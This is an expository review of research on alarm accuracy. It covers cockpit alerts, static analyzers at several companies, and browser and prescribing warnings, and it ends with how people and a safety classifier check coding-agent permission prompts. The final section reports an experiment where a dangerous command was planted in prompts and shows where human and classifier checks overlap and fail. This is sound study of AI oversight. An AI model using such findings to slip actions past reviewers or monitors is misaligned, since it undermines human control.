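Some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested 24 student pilots who had to keep a simulated aircraft steady while watching for other aircraft that might come too close. An alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses for half the pilots, and four false alarms for every miss for the other half.

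The pilots with more false alarms detected conflicts far better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and flew more steadily. They responded about a second slower in some conditions, which may have helped by giving the conflict more time to become obvious. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. They warned against assuming the result would hold for alarms that are mostly false, since about 70% of the alerts in their false-alarm-prone system were true.

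A few misses can also have large effects if people notice them. Gérard and Manzey (2010), in *Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?*, found that lowering precision from 90% to 70% reduced compliance by about a quarter. Lowering the negative predictive value from 98% to 93% reduced reliance by about as much. In the second chemical-plant experiment, the same drop in negative predictive value raised the share of green lights that people checked from almost none to about 40%.

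Manzey and colleagues also found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, contrary to Dixon's and Wiczorek's results. But their experiments could easily have hidden such an effect, because they varied precision by changing how common bad containers were. The groups with the most false alarms therefore also had the green lights that were most often correct. Wiczorek's experiment is the better test because it varied the accuracy of alarms and green lights separately, although it was much smaller.

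The strongest evidence that the cry-wolf effect is not inevitable comes from professionals at work. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts from actual operations, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with higher rates of false alerts did not leave true alerts unanswered or respond late more often, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often. In many cases, the controllers had acted before the alert sounded.

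These controllers were watching the aircraft themselves, so they could judge an alert against what they already knew. Their behaviour fits the second chemical-plant experiment, in which people who could check alarms rarely ignored them. Controllers may respond differently when a much larger share of alerts are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false.

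Together, these results do not support a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses. False alarms seem to do the most harm when they are very frequent, when people cannot easily check them, or when other work leaves no time for checking. Misses can do more harm than false alarms when they go unnoticed, because people keep relying on a system that has already failed.

### From students to programmers

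None of these experiments involved programmers. In Dixon's experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so students soon learned about each miss. Developers get no such signal, so the experiments probably overstate how quickly misses make people more careful and understate how much developers might come to rely on a checker that misses a lot.

Problems were also common in these experiments, which limited how low precision could go. Manzey and colleagues tested precision only as low as 10%, whereas Anthropic's classifier would have a precision of about 2% if 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous. People might willingly check alarms when one in ten is real but give up when only one in fifty is, and these results can't show at what precision they would stop.

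Checking was also unusually easy in the chemical-plant experiments. It always gave a definite answer, and responding to an alarm took little more than a click. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that this may have led people to act on alarms more often than they would in real work. A developer who examines a flagged command may still not know whether it is safe, and fixing flagged code can take hours. But developers know their own projects, as controllers know their airspace, and may recognise many false alarms at a glance.

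Most sessions lasted no more than two hours. Schuler and Yang's students changed their habits in about 17 minutes of trials, so behaviour over such a short time may be a poor guide to how someone behaves after using the same checker for a year. Participants also had to keep their alarms on, whereas developers who lose patience with a checker can often turn it off.

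## Why did developers ignore some static analyzers and act on others?

Several large companies have recorded when their programmers ignored a static analyzer and when they acted on its warnings. Sometimes a company kept the analysis the same and changed only how the warnings reached programmers, which comes close to an experiment. The teams that built the tools wrote most of these accounts, and they had some interest in showing that their latest approach worked.

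### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

FindBugs searches compiled Java code for patterns that tend to cause bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes how a small team at Google tried three times to make it part of engineers' work.

In 2006, the team began running FindBugs every night over Google's whole codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard. They had to leave their normal work to visit it, and the mix of old and new warnings distracted them.

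The team then sorted new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a "Fixit" week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, and 44% of those led to a bug report, but engineers fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix.

In the third attempt, FindBugs ran whenever an engineer sent a change for review, and its warnings appeared as comments beside the code. Engineers could hide warnings they didn't want, so colleagues saw different warnings for the same code, and one engineer could fix a problem that a teammate then added again. Engineers also lost confidence in the tool because of "effective false positives". Google dropped the system in 2011, when it replaced its review software. By 2014, just 35 developers ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them only once, according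 to Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*.

Personal settings also hid faults in the checkers. Google's book chapter on static analysis reports that complaints began as soon as the company removed these settings for a group of style checkers. The complaints revealed that a C++ checker had also been running on Objective-C files, where its results were useless. Nobody had reported the problem earlier because programmers had simply been hiding the warnings.

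Google defines an effective false positive as a report after which the developer took no positive action. This includes a correct warning that the developer doesn't act on because it's confusing, but not a mistaken warning that prompts someone to make the code clearer. Of the warnings that engineers reviewed during the Fixit week, 84% were effective false positives if only a fix counts as positive action, and at most 56% were if filing a bug report also counts.

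### Stopping the build or commenting on the change

Google's engineers also ignored compiler warnings, so the C++ compiler team made new checks produce errors, which stop code from compiling. Before enabling a check, the team fixed every existing instance of the problem in Google's codebase so that the new errors wouldn't interrupt anyone's work.

Google's Error Prone did the same for Java. Its first check caught a bug where a programmer had swapped two arguments, so the program tested whether an error message existed instead of whether a user ID did.

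An error that stops the build is very disruptive, so Google allowed no effective false positives among the checks that could cause one. Each check also had to be easy to understand and act on, and to address the code's correctness rather than its style.

Checks that could not meet this standard appeared as code review comments through a platform called Tricorder. Tricorder allowed up to 10% of these comments to be effective false positives, because people reviewing code expect some imperfect suggestions. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* acknowledges that its first author chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily, though the figure seemed to suit developers.

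Anyone involved in a review could click "Not useful" on a comment, and reviewers could click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with it. If the tool suggested a correction, the author could accept it by clicking "Apply fix". From these clicks, Sadowski and colleagues calculated a score for each analyzer:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

An analyzer whose rate of "Not useful" clicks reached 10% went on probation, and the Tricorder team could switch it off immediately if the rate exceeded 25%. More often, the team worked with the analyzer's author to fix it, and on several occasions disabled it in the meantime. In 2014, for example, a bug in a checker for code documentation caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. Its developer found the bug using the clicks and the attached complaints.

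### What the clicks leave out

By January 2018, Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and people clicked "Not useful" 250 times. Google puts the overall effective false-positive rate at "just below 5%", which matches the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks.

However, a ratio of clicks leaves out everyone who saw a comment and did nothing, so it differs from the effective false-positive rate as Google defines it. In 2014, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, which received 716 "Please fix" and 48 "Not useful" clicks. More than 99% of findings received neither. Most of these were about lines the author had not changed, and the review software hid such findings by default. Google could not measure how many findings people saw. Many developers also fixed problems without clicking anything. The true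 rate could be much higher than 5%, or somewhat lower.

Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues built a similar system at another company, described in *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis* (2021). Over eight weeks, it posted 20,834 comments from seven analyzers. Users marked 571 comments as not useful and 292 as resolved, so about two thirds of these verdicts were negative. The researchers also compared the first and last versions of each change, and estimated that developers had acted on 957 of 10,640 distinct comments, or 9%.

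Developers' clicks sometimes didn't match their actions at all. Nobody clicked a verdict on any comment from two of the analyzers, yet developers seem to have acted on 171 of those comments. One user clicked "Not useful" 162 times. In a follow-up survey, another developer disagreed with 32 of the 34 comments on a change but had not clicked "Not useful" on any of them. Clicks can quickly reveal a broken analyzer, but they are a poor guide to how many warnings people ignore.

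### The same analysis at night and during review

Facebook's experience with an analyzer called Infer separates the effect of timing from the effect of accuracy better than Google's does. Infer looks for errors that can crash an app, often by following a program's logic through several files. At first, Facebook ran it every night on its Android app's entire code. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them.

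*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that developers at first fixed almost none of the issues found by Infer, a static analyzer, even though its team believed that fewer than 20% of its reports were false. Facebook then ran the same analysis on each code change when its author submitted it for review, and posted any new problems as comments. Developers fixed over 70% of these.

Facebook's developers were not surprised that comments on new changes were acted on more often than nightly reports. Someone who receives a report about unrelated code has to put aside their current task and remember how that code works, whereas an author whose change is under review already has it in mind. The nightly reports could also go to the wrong person, since whoever caused the problem might have moved to other work or left the company. A comment on a new change nearly always reaches someone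 who knows the code.

The nightly reports and the review comments differed in more than timing. The reports covered old code, much of which was presumably running without obvious trouble, while the comments covered only problems that a change had just introduced. The colleague who has to approve the change also sees the comments, and Google lists this peer pressure among the benefits of showing warnings during review. The nightly trial was small, too. But a rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large to be chance, and accuracy can't explain it if the share of false reports stayed the same.

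The timing of a check also affects how many serious problems are left for it to find. Google surveyed developers who had encountered the same kinds of error at different stages. Developers considered 74% of the errors "real problems" when they saw them as compiler errors, but only 21% when they received corrections to code already in the codebase. Testing and review had probably caught most of the harmful errors by then.

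Relevance also seems to matter within a single review. Ljungberg and colleagues estimated that developers acted on 28.9% of comments about lines they had changed and 5.0% of comments about other lines. Some of this difference may be accidental, because people often rewrite the lines they are working on for other reasons. But several developers in the survey said that comments on unchanged lines did not belong in the review. One agreed with all of these comments but ignored them because they preferred to make those corrections separately.

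Permission prompts can be badly timed even though they come before the action runs. A developer who has turned to other work while the agent runs must first recall what it was doing, much like the developers who received Infer's nightly reports.

### When more false alarms are acceptable

A lower fix rate doesn't always mean developers value an analyzer less. Infer reported concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Developers fixed only about half of them, but told the Infer team they appreciated the reports because such errors are hard to debug. Engineers had asked for this analysis when they were about to convert part of the Android app to run several tasks at once, so the reports concerned a problem they already had.

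Facebook accepts more false alarms for security bugs than for other bugs. Its analyzer Zoncolan traces data that an attacker could control to places where it could do harm. In one example, an attacker could have altered a form so that submitting it deleted the user's account. If an analyzer misses such a bug, attackers may exploit it without anyone noticing. Signal detection theory also supports accepting more false alarms when misses do more harm.

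Facebook limits who sees Zoncolan's alarms. Security engineers, whose job includes sorting through alarms, can search the full list. Zoncolan checks each new change for only about a third of its alarm categories, and a security engineer on duty reviews alarms before blocking the change. Zoncolan comments directly on a programmer's change only in the most reliable categories.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports an action rate of about 80% for Zoncolan. Action rate is broader than fix rate because it counts any useful response, such as a security engineer asking a product team to investigate. The article gives only an overall figure, so the rate for the full list could be lower.

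Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook found, more than either manual reviews or reports from outsiders did. Facebook also knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. This count includes only bugs that somebody discovered another way, so the real number is probably higher.

### Correct warnings that people call wrong

In 2014, the Error Prone team at Google added a check for a function that inserts values into text wherever the placeholder "%s" appears. Programmers often assumed that the function accepted other placeholders, as similar functions do, and the check warned them that they had supplied too many values. About once a week, somebody reported that the warning was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. The warning was correct every time. The complaints stopped after the team changed the message to state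 that the function accepts only "%s".

Coverity, which sells a static analyzer, met the same reaction in meetings with potential customers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes how programmers commonly labelled a report false if they didn't understand it. They were seldom as plainly mistaken as one programmer who insisted that C allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. C does not allow this, and such a write can corrupt memory.

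In Coverity's experience, a false-report rate above 30% easily led people to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false reports. The company aimed for less than 20% in its established checkers. Bessey and colleagues based these thresholds on experience with about 700 customers, not on a controlled comparison.

"A Few Billion Lines of Code Later", a paper from the static analysis company Coverity, describes a vicious cycle in which people who distrust the tool label complex but real bugs as false, which makes them trust it even less. Correct reports can also start the cycle if people misunderstand them, so the company stopped believing that better technology alone could solve the problem. The first few reports matter most, because people tend to dismiss the whole tool if about the first three are false. An obviously stupid mistake also does more damage to trust than a subtle one.

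Coverity abandoned some analyses because their reports were hard to explain. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, the kind of check that Facebook's engineers later asked for. The product missed more bugs as a result, but customers rarely notice a missed bug unless they already know about it.

Finding more bugs could even annoy customers. One had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a new version of the tool raised the total to 3,600. The manager was furious that the update had apparently undone his team's work, and wanted to know why the tool had not found the extra errors the first time.

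Guo and Engler (2009), in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, measured part of this loss of trust by following 2,125 Coverity reports on the Linux kernel from 2006 to 2007. Volunteers could investigate a report and mark it as a true bug, a false positive or unsure.

For the two checkers with the most false reports, developers triaged 72% of reports from the first scan but only 37% and 41% of those from later scans. Across all checkers, the share fell only from 63% to 59%. Developers seem to have lost patience with particular checkers rather than with the whole tool. In laboratory experiments, false alarms sometimes reduced people's trust in everything a system reported, but the alarms in those experiments did not come from separately named checkers.

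The effect on later reports in the same file was smaller. After developers marked a report as false, they triaged 56% of the reports from the next scan of that file, compared with 67% after a true bug and 50% when they had triaged nothing in the previous scan. Developers who investigate a false report at least care about the file, so a file's importance probably affects these figures as much as trust does.

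Delay may also have made reports harder to judge. When developers triaged a report after more than a year, they marked it as unsure 54% of the time, compared with 17% for reports they triaged sooner. But they tended to deal with easy reports first, so the late ones were probably harder to begin with.

### What developers say they want

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, all of whom considered static analysis worthwhile. Nineteen had trouble understanding the results, and 17 complained that the tools were hard to customise. Fifteen said the tools fitted poorly into their work, and one developer said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." Fourteen criticised the output, including false positives and the number of warnings.

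Many of these developers wanted to hide individual warnings, at least for a while. Google's experience suggests that such settings help the individual but hurt the team. Google compromised by letting whole projects choose optional checks, so that everyone working on the same code saw the same results.

*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) surveyed 375 developers at Microsoft. Their biggest complaint was that analyzers had the wrong checks on by default, such as rules about how to name variables. Badly written messages ranked second, too many false positives third, and missed bugs near the bottom.

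In the survey, 90% of developers said they would tolerate an analyzer if 5% of its reports were false, but only 47% would tolerate 15% and 24% would tolerate 20%. These answers suggest that an analyzer that barely met Coverity's 20% target would satisfy about a quarter of them.

But when developers had to choose between fewer false reports and fewer missed bugs, they split almost evenly, with 49.3% preferring fewer false reports. They may care about missed bugs when a question reminds them of the trade-off but seldom think about missed bugs otherwise.

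False reports may also be a less common reason for giving up an analyzer than these complaints suggest. Only 9% of the developers had stopped using one. The main reasons they gave were that their team no longer required it, that they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one, or that they couldn't find one that suited their needs. Developers who keep running an analyzer because their team requires it may still ignore most of its warnings, which the survey did not measure.

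Most developers in the survey wanted warnings in their code editor, and code review was only their third choice. Yet Google and Facebook had the most success with warnings that do not stop the build when they showed them during code review. The survey asked developers what they preferred, whereas the companies observed what developers did. Google also chose review for a practical reason: its developers used many different editors, but nearly all their code went through the same review software.

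The problems developers most want analyzers to find may not be the ones that do the most harm. Christakis and Bird examined 256 serious failures in Microsoft's online services and classified 65% as reliability errors, but developers had ranked reliability ninth among the problems they wanted analyzers to detect. A company that kept only its most popular checks could therefore lose some that prevent serious failures.

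### When developers have to read every warning

False alarms can still be very common. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms in advertising software at the Chinese technology company Tencent, mainly to test whether language models could filter out the false ones. Tencent reviewers had judged 76% of the alarms false. The share rises above 90% if it includes records that the researchers left out, many because part of the code was missing.

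Tencent's analyzer produces so many false alarms partly because the company would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a bug. By Coverity's rule of thumb, developers should have stopped paying attention to it. But Tencent runs the analyzer on every change and requires a developer to review every alarm. If the developer decides an alarm is false, a second person checks that decision.

The five employees interviewed estimated that each inspection took about ten minutes. If 76% of alarms are false and each of those needs two inspections, Tencent spends a little over an hour of staff time for each real bug it finds. If 90% are false, it spends more than three hours. That time may be well spent where a bug could be very costly.

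The study covered only three types of bug in one part of the company. It also used the reviewers' own verdicts to decide which alarms were false, so it could not show whether people who had seen many false alarms had started dismissing real ones.

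## What do high override rates in browsers and hospitals show?

Web browsers and hospital prescribing systems have produced some of the largest records of people dismissing warnings. The override rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss or click through, is often above 50% in both. But someone who dismisses a warning may be ignoring a danger or correctly recognising a false alarm, and the override rate includes both.

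### What a 90% override rate allows

Suppose that people see 1,000 warnings, of which 50 matter, and override 900 of them. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Important warnings heeded | Important warnings overridden | False alarms heeded | False alarms overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise every important warning | 50 | 0 | 50 | 900 |
| People override at random | 5 | 45 | 95 | 855 |
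| People heed only false alarms | 0 | 50 | 100 | 850 |

The override rate is 90% in every row, although people catch every danger in the first row and none in the last. The rate proves that people missed dangers only when it is higher than the share of false alarms, which is 95% here. If people overrode 98% of these 1,000 warnings, they would heed only 20, so they would miss at least 30 of the 50 dangers.

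Judging whether each override was correct gives more information, but the result can still mislead. Important warnings are so rare that even in the last row, 94% of overrides are correct. A hospital could truthfully report that figure after its staff had overridden every important warning. The share of important warnings that people override is more informative, and calculating it requires judging the warnings they heeded as well.

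An override rate does measure the burden warnings place on people. If each of the 900 warnings takes ten seconds to dismiss, people spend two and a half hours dismissing them, whether or not they should.

### Millions of browser warnings

Security experts used to be pessimistic about browser warnings. According to one well-known remark, users will choose dancing pigs over security every time. Laboratory studies seemed to support this view, and in one of them 55% to 100% of participants clicked through certificate warnings. But when other researchers repeated that study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, for instance by making them feel safe.

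Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, instead recorded what people did during ordinary browsing. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, with these override rates:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may trick people into revealing passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
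| Certificate error (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The override rate is a fair measure of how often malware and phishing warnings fail. Both browsers used a Google list of dangerous sites that contained very few errors, so nearly every override was a mistake. Most people heeded these warnings, which contradicts the remark about dancing pigs.

People may have had a reason for some of the mistakes. Chrome showed a malware warning even when a reputable site had only loaded an advertisement from a dangerous one, whereas Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people might not believe a warning about a site they trusted. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014) found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited before. Trusting a familiar site is usually sensible, but it is dangerous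 if somebody has hacked the site.

Certificate errors are much harder to interpret. A secure website presents a digital certificate to prove its identity, and the browser shows a warning if the certificate fails a check. The warning may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, or that the site's owner forgot to renew the certificate.

False alarms of this kind are common. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) reported that Chrome users saw hundreds of millions of certificate warnings a month when there was no attack. More than half of the errors came from the user's own device or network, for example because the computer's clock was wrong. Governments ran 65% of the most-visited sites with warnings, so people paying taxes online might have had to override a warning.

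Most overrides of certificate warnings were therefore probably correct. But the data can't show how many were wrong, because an attacker who intercepts a connection can also block the error report. Experts also disagree about what people should do when a warning is a false alarm. Some want people to heed false alarms too, which would put pressure on site owners to fix their certificates. On this view, the ideal override rate for false alarms is 0%. Others want warnings that help people recognise false alarms and continue, which would make the ideal rate 100%.

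### Is it the design or the user?

Chrome users overrode certificate warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users, but these rates don't reliably measure carelessness. The Firefox figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions. Chrome also blocked people from overriding warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the study excluded those warnings. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap, if Chrome users would always have heeded those warnings.

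The browsers also differed in how long they stored an override. Firefox stored it permanently by default, while Chrome soon showed the same warning again. Someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning would see two warnings in Firefox and override one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person would see ten warnings and override nine, a rate of 90%.

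In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues isolated the effect of design by showing a copy of Firefox's certificate warning to randomly chosen Chrome users in 2013. The override rate fell from 68% to 56%. Adding a picture of a policeman or a criminal to Chrome's own warning made almost no difference. Requiring an extra click also had little effect, since 98% of people who took the first step past the copied warning also took the second. The researchers estimated that design explained between a third and half of the gap between the two browsers' override rates.

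A bolder redesign had a larger effect. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced". This reduced the override rate from 69% to 42%. Putting the new, simpler text into the old layout reduced it only to 68%. After Chrome adopted the redesign in 2014, the rate among its ordinary users fell from 63% to 38% and was still 39% several months later.

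The redesign persuaded more people to turn back without teaching them to recognise an attack. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people the new text and asked which of two things might happen if they ignored the warning. 49% chose correctly, which is no better than guessing, compared with 38% for the old text. Because false alarms are so common, most of the extra people who turned back were probably avoiding harmless sites. The study could not determine how many people the redesign protected from real attacks.

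In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt varied only how long Chrome saved an override, and kept the warning's appearance the same. Their field experiment covered 1.6 million warnings. People overrode 44% of warnings when Chrome saved overrides until the end of the browsing session, 30% when it saved them for a week, and 25% when it saved them for three months.

This improvement could occur even if nobody became more careful. Out of 100 warnings, people at first heeded 56 and overrode 44. If Chrome stops showing 25 repeats that people would have overridden, they still heed 56 and override only 19, so the override rate falls to about 25%. People might also pay more attention when they see fewer warnings, but the override rate can't separate the two effects.

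The researchers also looked for mistaken overrides. Their "regret rate" measured how often people who had overridden a warning heeded it when it appeared again. The rate was 16% when Chrome kept overrides only until the session ended, 21% when it kept them for a week and 26% when it kept them for three months. The measure is imperfect because someone may leave a page out of distraction rather than regret. Google chose one week, accepting a slightly higher regret rate in exchange for many fewer repeated warnings.

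### When a warning becomes too familiar

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they experience repeatedly. It can make people overlook a warning even if every earlier one was correct. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied it in two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*.

In the first, 15 people looked at images of security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Some warnings always looked the same, while others changed colour, gained a symbol, or appeared with a zoom or a jiggle. Activity in brain areas that process images fell as people saw warnings repeatedly within a session. People's eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent the overall decline. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance.

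The second experiment tested behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students not to install apps with any of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos, and made them pass a quiz on the list. Overriding a warning that listed one of these permissions therefore counted as a mistake.

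Students whose warnings always looked the same overrode 13% of risky ones at the start and 45% at the end. For students whose warnings kept changing, the rate rose from 13% to only 24%. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation occurred even with few warnings.

Familiarity may be only part of the explanation. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning about deleted photos kept their photos. Some may have learned that the warnings were false. Changing a warning's appearance can restore attention to it but doesn't make it accurate, so this learning could help explain why overrides also rose among students whose warnings changed.

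Habituation also seems to be only one of many reasons people override warnings in everyday life. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. Their reasons varied with the situation, and the study found no dominant problem, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions.

### What clinicians override

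Prescribing systems warn clinicians about possible problems with an order, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020), also a review, found almost the same range, 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

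*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts over three years. The researchers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, which suggests that about a quarter of all the alerts led to an inappropriate override.

An override rate alone does not show whether clinicians were right to dismiss the alerts. They overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts recommending a change because of a patient's kidney function, but the researchers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

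An inappropriate override does not necessarily injure a patient, because a clinician may already be watching for the problem or the patient may be lucky. Van der Sijs and colleagues also pointed out that harm that follows an overridden alert is not always preventable.

Hospitals can reduce overrides by interrupting clinicians only for more serious problems. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals. One showed all its drug-combination alerts the same way. The other blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted clinicians about moderately serious ones, and showed alerts for the rest without interrupting.

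Clinicians at the second hospital, which sorted alerts into tiers, complied with all of the most serious alerts because the system blocked those orders. Clinicians at the first hospital complied with 34%. The moderately serious alerts are a better test of tiering because clinicians could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% at the second hospital and 10% at the first. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the study measured compliance, not harm to patients.

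Forcing people to comply with an alert can lower its override rate but also cause harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

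### Fatigue, habituation and judgment

People may override a warning because they have received too many (fatigue), because it looks too familiar (habituation), or because they have good reason to think it is wrong. Showing fewer warnings should help with fatigue, and changing how they look should help with habituation. If people have good reason to dismiss the warnings, the warnings need to become more accurate, and making them more forceful would only waste time.

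Ancker and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017). They studied 112 primary care clinicians who received both drug alerts and reminders about their patients' care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during the same visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

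The researchers found no effect of workload itself, and no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that uninformative repeats made clinicians less responsive than a busy schedule or the passage of time did. But the study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders tend to have more complicated problems, so their clinicians may have had good reasons to deal with something else first.

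Browser data show the same ambiguity. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users overrode the most common certificate error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates. About half of the overrides came within 1.7 seconds for the common error and within 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of fatigue. But a quick decision can also be informed, for example if someone has seen the same harmless error on their office network every day for a year.

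Developers may be even more likely than other people to override warnings. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, overrode 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. People using Chrome's nightly test version overrode 55% of malware warnings, compared with 23% for the standard version. Akhawe and Felt suggested that technical skill might make people more willing to take risks, but the pattern did not hold for every warning, and they did not measure skill directly.

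Developers also have more control over their warnings than most clinicians and browser users do. A developer who keeps approving the same harmless command can often write a rule that allows it, much as Chrome now remembers an override for a week. The override rate for the remaining warnings may fall even if the developer reads them no more carefully. If the developer switches a checker off, it produces no warnings to override and no record of the dangers it would have caught.

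## How closely do people check what a coding agent asks to do?

People who use coding agents approve nearly every permission prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. But when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time.

Anthropic may be right that many users click through prompts by reflex, but the 97% approval rate it cites is weak evidence for this. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who looks only for danger approves 99.9% of requests, and somebody who reads nothing approves 100%. Users rejected about 30 requests per 1,000. If only 1 of those 1,000 was dangerous, most of the rejections were false alarms or had nothing to do with danger. A developer might reject a harmless command because the agent has misunderstood the task.

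The 39% rejection rate for plans partly reflects how often a first draft needs changes, so it doesn't show that people examine plans 13 times as closely as commands. A plan describes what the agent would build, which the user is well placed to judge, and sending it back is a normal way to improve it. The 17 experienced developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described going back and forth with agents over plans, for instance asking why a design needed two classes. Developers quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) put effort into planning so that they could later leave the agent to work alone.

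### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts by showing them a request it knew to be dangerous. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

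Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier together stopped 943 commands. Adding the testers' separate judgment to the classifier's stopped only 6 more commands, which raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

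If the testers and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They rejected fewer than half that many, so both seem to have had trouble with the same commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a few difficult ones could account for most of the overlap.

These testers would have lost very little protection by leaving the checking to the classifier, but someone who reads every command carefully could lose a lot. Anthropic acknowledged in March that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for such a person.

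The experiment's published results count only the dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and a tester who rejected one prompt in seven at random would have done about as well as the average tester. A fair comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that the classifier and the testers rejected, which the announcement doesn't give for this experiment. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it probably didn't score 89% by blocking indiscriminately.

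### Would developers do better in their own code?

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the results in the same post that announced the classifier would become the default. An outside company recorded the testers' decisions, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance. But the result also depends on the situation Anthropic put the testers in.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they could reasonably and correctly have assumed that nothing they approved would do harm. Developers in their own projects have more to lose and can more easily tell when a command doesn't belong. But knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful. Lack of skill isn't an obvious explanation either, since Anthropic's chart of the results describes them as "paid developers".

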